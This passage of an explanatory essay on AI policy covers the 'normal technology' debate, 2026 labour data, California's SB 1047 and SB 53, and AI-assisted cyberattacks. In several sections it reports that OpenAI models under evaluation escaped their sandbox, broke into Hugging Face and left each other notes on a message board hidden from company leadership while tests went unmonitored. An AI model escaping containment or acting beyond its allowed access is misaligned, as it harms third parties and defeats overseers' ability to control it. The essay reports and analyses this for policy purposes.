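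Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that having access to a tool is different from using it seriously. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys measured different things, so neither figure refutes the other. The economic effects depend mostly on average use, but a few bold users can be enough to cause an accident or an attack.

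The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, which face little regulation and already know how to use their models. They could automate AI research without waiting for slower adopters such as hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

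The AI Futures team thinks a superintelligence could overcome even those obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. It might also need much less experience than AI does today. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars took can't be a fixed limit on learning. This is a strong objection to treating past delays as permanent, but faster learning wouldn't shorten every delay, such as a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

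Competition could also lead people to deploy AI too soon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often race to cut corners on safety, but they note that regulation ended such races in meatpacking, mining and aviation. They also point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo did well while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They offer social media as a counterexample, because its social harms are hard to trace to one product and regulators were slow to act. They see less reason for countries to race, since an accident mostly hurts the country that was careless. But they leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures team counts the military among the three most important adopters of AI, along with governments and the AI companies, so someone could accept the essay's whole argument about civilian competition and still fear an arms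 race.

Unreleased systems are a harder problem for the thesis, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment rather than its development. The models that intruded on Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Limited access and live monitoring, the kind of controls the essay recommends, might have stopped them. But the models caused trouble at another company before any customer had adopted them.

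The two sides also disagree about uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the doubt. The AI Futures team replies that people also called a pandemic speculative in early 2020, and that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to ignore it. This reply is right but a little unfair to the essay, which recommends research on the danger and defences that would also work against a misaligned system.

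A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that slow early effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be correct, because not slowing down defenders is even more important if AI is abnormal. People can therefore support resilience even if they reject the claim that AI is normal technology.

### Common ground with *AI 2027*

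In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, jointly with three of the *AI 2027* authors. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and written the first draft. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. They also agreed that if people built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor thereby said what would count against their own view, which Andreessen had asked the pessimists to do for theirs.

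The *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a laboratory could produce it without long experience in the real world. Both sides thought that alignment was unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems. But they disagreed about controls, which the *AI 2027* team expected to fail once AI became much more capable than people.

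They agreed on outside audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. This second point was a concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, because secret progress would hardly matter if risk came only from products in use.

Both sides expected the world of early 2029 to look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs. An ordinary labour market in 2026 therefore can't show which side is right. Both sides also agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the Navier–Stokes solution proved them wrong within ten months. But that prediction was about what AI can do, and the normal-technology thesis is mainly about what happens after AI gains an ability.

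### Jobs, output and use in 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The unemployment rate shows no sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale, but it may be low partly because of spending on AI itself. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data centres and the related stock market boom had lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Without them, the rate might have been around 4.3%, which is still low, but the difference could hide some early job losses.

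The pattern among young workers is less reassuring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment among those in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employers seemed to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and there was little sign of a similar fall in base pay.

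Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept growing well after interest rates had peaked.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to the gap in exposed occupations without being unemployed.

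These results fit a technology that disrupts particular occupations before it changes the whole economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Yet if AI caused even half of the 19% gap, it did so within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is quick compared with electrification.

AI's effect on output is also modest so far. Furman estimates that data centre construction has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment goes on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. These figures measure spending on AI rather than what people accomplish with it, so they are a poor test of the adoption-lag argument. Productivity is a better test, and Furman sees early signs of a gain that are "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, also found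 small effects on productivity. They attributed the recent pickup in productivity mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that consumers and firms were adopting AI quickly, but that most firms still used it lightly or not at all. The AI Futures team prefers to measure adoption by what customers will pay, which makes it look faster. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue, which is unusually high for such young products but still less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output.

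The economic half of the thesis has held up well. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that a reader can consistently accept either this half or the half about safety without the other. Low unemployment can't show whether ordinary controls will hold against a more capable AI.

Their prediction that AI would spread slowly in high-stakes work also looks doubtful. In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, faster than people can guard against the risks. How much this matters depends on what the AI does there, since drafting maintenance reports is far less dangerous than operating a power grid. But if Pendleton and colleagues are right, caution isn't slowing adoption as much as the essay predicted.

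### The 2026 revision

On 10 November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, joined by the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani, announced a new nonprofit research organisation and restated their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they place themselves between two camps. The first expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle to change. It includes many heads of AI companies and some of their strongest critics, who want to slow AI's progress because they share this expectation. The second treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them.

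Narayanan and Kapoor had already called AI transformative in 2025. The clearest change since then is in how they treat recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, they said that researchers were nowhere close to it, and explained that they didn't discuss it much because it wouldn't lead to superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues now take it seriously, and the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards it. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also concede that institutions need serious reform, and they criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake, such as opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

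They still maintain that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes more than progress in AI's abilities will. They also don't accept that AI self-improvement is close. Most tests of it use tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Google DeepMind's October finding of no overall speed-up in its research fits this view, while METR's estimate for Anthropic fits it less well.

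Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central, with alignment as only one of many protections. Their account of the two camps helps explain the neglect. People who think everything depends on the AI itself try to align it, slow it or restrict who has it, while people who want to preserve existing institutions try to limit its use. Neither group has much reason to prepare society for capable AI that is already widely available. Another reason, given in the 2025 essay, is that governments have long spent too little on preventing disasters such as pandemics, whether or not AI is involved.

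Building resilience also takes time, and the adoption-lag argument suggests it may take a lot. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of slow change is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. An organisation that takes decades to replace equipment it knows is outdated will probably also be slow to install defences against AI, and attackers won't wait until those defences are in place.

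## California's SB 1047 and the use of these arguments in lawmaking

In 2024 California nearly enacted the first American law on the safety of advanced AI. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, better known as SB 1047. Its opponents used many of the standard arguments against worrying about the technology. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

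### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to companies that spent more than $10 million on computing to adapt a covered model, so a start-up that spent $5 million adapting someone else's model had no duties as a developer.

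The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

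Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to promptly shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the plan with secrets removed, and the state's attorney general could ask for the full version. The developer also had to test the model before releasing it or using it for anything except training and evaluation, and could not go ahead if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

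From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked developers' compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and could not have stopped employees from telling the state about concerns over critical harm or punished them for doing so. The attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

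### Three kinds of opposition

Eight California members of Congress urged Newsom to reject the bill because its concerns were "hypothetical", and some technology leaders called them "science fiction", according to Mission Local. Both groups were applying Ng's argument to a law. Nobody in 2024 knew of a model that could cause a critical harm, and the bill's own findings referred to what future development "may" make possible. But the bill's central requirement was that developers find out whether their models could cause such harm. A developer that found its model harmless could record the tests and release it, so the objection was stronger against banning models than against testing them.

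In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, Wiener told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was right that loss of control over an AI system was not science fiction. But the bill was mainly meant to prevent mass casualties, which have not happened, so the incident doesn't settle how likely they are.

Other opponents made claims about the bill's effects that its text didn't support. The start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. An early version did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have been enough. Legislators also removed the provision before the final vote. Some critics said the shutdown rule would make it impossible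 to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the final text, the rule covered only copies that the developer controlled.

The business group CalChamber said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and put California's position as a global hub at tremendous risk. Nobody can now test that forecast. California's AI companies have kept growing under the law that Newsom signed a year later, but that law requires much less of them.

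The objection about open-weight models was still serious, for a different reason. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care against critical harms, including those from other people's cheap adaptations. For some models, withholding the weights might have been the only way to comply. Start-ups and researchers who rely on free models would then have had fewer to use, even though the bill placed no duties on them.

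Critics also worried about liability, because no court had decided what "reasonable care" means for a language model. Doctors and carmakers are held to similarly vague standards, and the bill gave judges some guidance, such as comparing a developer's safety plan with those of its competitors. Even so, a company would not have learned exactly what the standard required until someone sued.

The third serious objection was that a state is the wrong authority to regulate weapons risks and products sold worldwide. Ro Khanna, one of the eight members of Congress, still held this view after the July incident and told Mission Local that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level". A single national rule would be simpler, but none existed in 2024, and Congress hasn't passed one since.

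Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Wiener's main argument, which was that people have a habit of waiting for a technology to do harm "and then wringing our hands". ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that Wiener also called the bill a commonsense measure that turned companies' existing commitments into law. That description understated what the bill required. Leading companies had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, but they hadn't promised to undergo yearly outside audits or report safety incidents to a state prosecutor within 72 hours, and their voluntary promises didn't carry a $10 million fine.

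### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message* he agreed with Wiener that California could not afford "to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and accepted that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He wrote that small, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI's abilities were developing.

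TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener complained Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, because a rule can miss some dangerous systems while burdening harmless ones. Newsom was probably right that small models can be dangerous, since the drug-design system that suggested thousands of possible chemical weapons in 2022 was far below the $100 million threshold. But that is a reason to add rules for small models, and it doesn't justify having none for large ones.

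His preference for judging systems by their use has a larger gap. Companies test their most powerful models before anyone uses them, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the July 2026 incident. A law that applied only to systems in use would not have covered that model. The demand for evidence was reasonable, but companies hold much of that evidence, and the bill's tests, audits and incident reports were ways to get it from them.

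### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Incidents to report | Those that raise the risk of critical harm | Mainly those that cause death, injury or a catastrophe |
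| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees in critical safety roles |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that Wiener made or accepted changes that excluded thousands of junior and mid-level staff from the law's whistleblower protections while he was bargaining with industry in the final weeks.

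The July 2026 incident was the first real test of SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died or been injured, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that later in August the company asked California to toughen the law, which it had originally opposed. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including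 on loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Its sponsor, assembly member Alex Bores, says the version legislators passed in 2025 would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident, and that lobbying by OpenAI, a16z and others weakened it before the governor signed it in December. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says the final version has about the same reporting threshold as SB 53. Bores is not a neutral source, but the July hack fell well below that threshold, which supports his main point.

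### Washington against the states

In the summer of 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's budget bill to block most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Many senators objected to overriding state laws on matters such as child safety when there was no federal law to replace them, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators worried about catastrophic risk.

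In December 2025 Trump tried again with an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes Colorado's AI law as the test case.

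Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. States would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years. In exchange, the leading developers would have faced an outside audit twice a year, twice as often as under SB 1047. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By September, members had introduced dozens of other AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

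The industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the fund backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, picked Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave Public First Action less than a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Wiener's own campaign for Congress.

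The election results don't show whether the spending worked. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. A large fund can also influence legislators it never targets, because they can see what happened to those it did target.

In early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies had begun to adopt Trump's voluntary safety framework. This left SB 53 as the main binding rule on catastrophic risk in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

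### What the veto may have cost

Whether SB 1047 would have made a difference in July 2026 is a matter of judgement, because nobody knows how companies, courts or Congress would have reacted to it. But the bill's text shows which of its rules would have applied.

SB 1047 would almost certainly have covered the main model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's leading models. Such models very probably cost more than $100 million to train.

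SB 1047's ban on risky use would probably not have applied, because the bill exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. A prosecutor could have argued that it was unreasonable to test hacking ability with the usual safeguards off and a route to the internet open, but OpenAI believed it had closed that route.

The **safety plan** requirement would have applied, since the plan had to cover a model's whole life, including development. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitored its agents in ordinary internal use but did not monitor evaluations by default. A good plan would have required monitoring evaluations too. However, OpenAI would have written the plan itself, with much larger disasters in mind, and the plan that SB 53 already required did not prevent the intrusion.

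The bill's shutdown requirement would have applied but changed little, because OpenAI could already stop the tests and did so after an alert on 19 July. Until then, the people who could have stopped the tests didn't know what the models were doing.

The bill would have required yearly audits, with the first due during 2026, perhaps after July. An auditor would have been unlikely to find the unknown software flaw that the models exploited, but might well have noticed that nobody was monitoring the tests. An audit would have made a bigger difference afterwards. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated, had to agree not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, whereas the bill would have given an auditor access to unredacted documents and required a published report on compliance.

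SB 1047's duty to report incidents is the strongest part of the case against the veto. The duty had no exemption for evaluations. It covered models acting on their own and critical failures of controls, provided that the incident "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm. Its value would have depended on when the 72-hour reporting period began.

| Event that might have started the clock | Report due | Timing relative to the intrusion on 11 July |
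|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees an agent use the internet without permission | Around the end of May | About six weeks before |
| 5 July: staff open a security incident after an outage | 8 July | Three days before |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion | 23 July | Twelve days after |

The report would have been useless as a warning on the last of these dates, since OpenAI told the public on 21 July anyway. It could have mattered a great deal on the first, because OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board the agents had been using to share discoveries. A legal duty to report might have made someone tell the leadership in May. But the bill also gave OpenAI room to decide that a few agents leaving each other notes did not raise the risk of mass casualties.

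SB 1047's whistleblower protection would have applied to more people than SB 53's does. The employee who spoke to Booth said related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. Under SB 1047, someone in that position could have gone to the attorney general with legal protection, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protection would have helped only if someone had had that level of concern before July.

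The threat of a fine might have made OpenAI more careful, though a few tens of millions of dollars is a small sum for such a company. The state could still sue after the veto, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general did so in November over OpenAI's lack of safeguards, but SB 1047 would have given him more specific duties to enforce.

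SB 1047 would probably have produced a fuller public account and might have produced an earlier warning, but it probably would not have prevented the intrusion. Some supporters make stronger claims. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the bill could have helped prevent such incidents, and a former OpenAI employee said it would have put state policy about two years ahead. That overstates the delay for the provisions that survived, since SB 53 became law one year after the veto, but the delay may be longer than two years for audits, which California still doesn't require.

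The bill would also have had drawbacks. If an audit and the related paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be 5% of the cost of training the cheapest covered model and 0.5% for one that cost $1 billion, so the large developers could have afforded it. The reporting rule might have overwhelmed the attorney general's office, because models escape from test environments fairly often and a cautious company would report every case. A badly designed audit could also have given the public the false sense of security that Newsom feared.

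SB 1047 would probably have done the most harm by leading developers to withhold open-weight models. Defenders use those models too, and foreign developers beyond California's practical reach would have kept releasing theirs. Most of that harm would have come from making developers responsible for other people's adaptations of their models. A narrower bill could have dropped that rule and kept the audits and the 72-hour reports.

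## The cyberattacks of 2026 and what earlier preparation might have saved

Members of Congress called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical" in 2024, when nobody could yet point to a wave of AI-assisted attacks. Such a wave had occurred by the autumn of 2026. AI-assisted hacking is the clearest case so far of a specific warning about AI coming true within months, so it gives some idea of what earlier preparation might have saved.

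### The warnings

In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that skilled attackers would very probably automate more of their work with AI by 2027. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable if defences didn't improve, but considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by then. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the agency also expected more attacks of familiar kinds rather than new ones, and a growing divide between organisations that kept pace and those that fell behind.

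In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out nearly every stage of a spying campaign autonomously. Adamski, Joyce and Ames (2025), in *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks*, treated the report as a call to action. They work for PwC, which sells security advice, but Joyce is also a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to build attack tools such as malware. The figure covers only users whom one company caught, so it doesn't describe hackers in general.

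The most direct response was Project Glasswing, which from April 2026 gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic withheld from the public. Their head start was short because Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June.

That month the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

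### Old weaknesses, found faster

AI-assisted attacks began to rise about three months later. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had adopted software designed to help security teams test their own defences with AI agents. They ran it with cheap open models or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

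Project Glasswing could have done little about this. Anthropic restricted only its own best model, while the attackers used models that were already easy to get. The project also aimed to repair software flaws, but much of what the attackers exploited was carelessness. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. But AI agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. According to the agency, they can find a forgotten key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

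Attacks can surge without any new method. Suppose an organisation has 200 places where an attacker could try to get in, each with a small chance of being weak.

chance of finding a weakness = 1 − (1 − chance that each place is weak)^(number of places checked)

| Places the attacker checks | If 1% of places are weak | If 0.1% are weak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

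If an organisation has a weakness in 1% of the places an attacker could check, a person who gives up after ten places will usually fail, while an AI agent that checks 200 will usually succeed. If the organisation reduces the rate to 0.1%, the agent will usually fail too. These numbers are invented, and real weaknesses tend to cluster in badly run organisations, but the calculation fits the NCSC's view that the old advice still works and that AI has reduced the margin for error.

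The agency also said that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The current tools are noisy and easy to detect, but a quieter attacker might have escaped notice. The agency warned that future tools may be stealthier.

The agency's earlier statements also show how hard it is to spot such a rise in time. On 3 November, British officials said that software companies were discovering far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency reported a rise that had begun in September. Both statements could be true, since the attackers were mostly using old flaws rather than newly discovered ones. Or the agency may not have recognised the rise until late November, more than two months after it began.

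### Japan's breach reports

Japan has more precise figures because companies there must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published monthly counts in *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data Through Unauthorised Access*, and the daily rates below are calculated from those counts.

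| Period in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The commission received fewer than 7 reports a day in spring and about 52 a day in early October. The numbers of people affected by each leak since April add up to 260 million, about twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that the total counts many people more than once and leaves out financial and telecommunications companies.

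The ninefold rise in reports may overstate the rise in attacks, because one attack can produce many reports. When a company hands its data to a contractor, both may report the same leak, and an attack on one cloud provider can affect hundreds of clients. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that found fewer than 10 breaches a month at such providers until the summer and 52 in November. One attack, on the KARTE service on 13 November, affected about 2,200 companies. If each filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

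Double counting probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The commission received 22 reports of very large leaks in the first 16 days of October, compared with 19 in the previous six months.

The commission's figures also don't show how many attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) says only that AI is thought to have played a part in many of the breaches. On 5 November, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office called the use of AI highly likely, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Attackers Very Likely Using AI* (2026). The office suspected that attackers were combining weaknesses that each looked minor. Sophos, a security company, notes that AI's help often leaves no trace, and infers that its true share is higher than anyone can prove. This is plausible, but Sophos sells protection against these attacks, and the lack of traces also makes it hard to rule out other causes.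 The Japanese figures are therefore good evidence that breaches rose sharply at about the time the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks increase, but weaker evidence that AI was responsible.

### The PHP flaws

In October defenders also had to deal with a threat to PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024 but could see no way to exploit them, so the bugs stayed in place. In 2026 a different group, at Calif, used AI to help develop working attacks.

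Calif told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language. Over the following months, they quietly arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fixes before the public release on 21 October. Rumours spread that the details had leaked, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports of websites going into maintenance mode as a precaution.

The secret mostly held, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first known attempt to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Arghire also reports "mass activity" soon after the fixes came out, though most of it seems to have failed. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote in late October that the publicly available attack programs didn't work and that there was no evidence yet of any breach caused by the flaws. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*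 reports much the same. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, says that the attack "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with the other reports.

On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a related flaw had reopened the same attack path. By early December, people were asking whether the alarm had been excessive, a question Irei (2026) framed in *PHP2Shell postmortem* as "real emergency or mass hysteria".

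It is hard to tell a successful defence from a false alarm, because very little happens in either case. If the fixes alone had prevented a disaster, attackers should have broken into unpatched servers in large numbers. Whittaker wrote nine days after the release that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched, yet there had been no wave of break-ins. Disaster was probably avoided mainly because the flaws were very difficult to exploit, which is why Whittaker and Sanabria both spoke of luck. The early fixes were still worthwhile, since at least one attacker had started before the public release and nobody knew how many others would work out the method.

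The 2024 decision to leave the bugs alone is easier to criticise now. Volunteers with too little time have to ignore some problems, and it makes sense to ignore a bug that nobody can exploit. But that judgement depended on what attackers could do in 2024, and nobody seems to have revisited it as AI improved. Whittaker links to a Reuters interview in which the foundation's director said it had one full-time staff member. Bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same, and large technology companies that rely on PHP don't pay their share.

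### The cost of hurrying

Installing fixes quickly can also cause failures. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

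The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. One case doesn't show that hurried patching often causes outages, but the pressure to hurry is growing. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

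If one fix in a thousand breaks something important, an organisation that installs 50 fixes a month can expect a failure about every 20 months, while one that installs 1,000 can expect about one a month. Testing each fix first would prevent some of these failures, but it would also give attackers more time to use the flaw the fix is meant to repair. An organisation that knows exactly what software it runs, and can quickly undo a bad update, can install fixes faster with less risk. Building that ability takes time, so an organisation has to start before an emergency.

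### A break-in for $168

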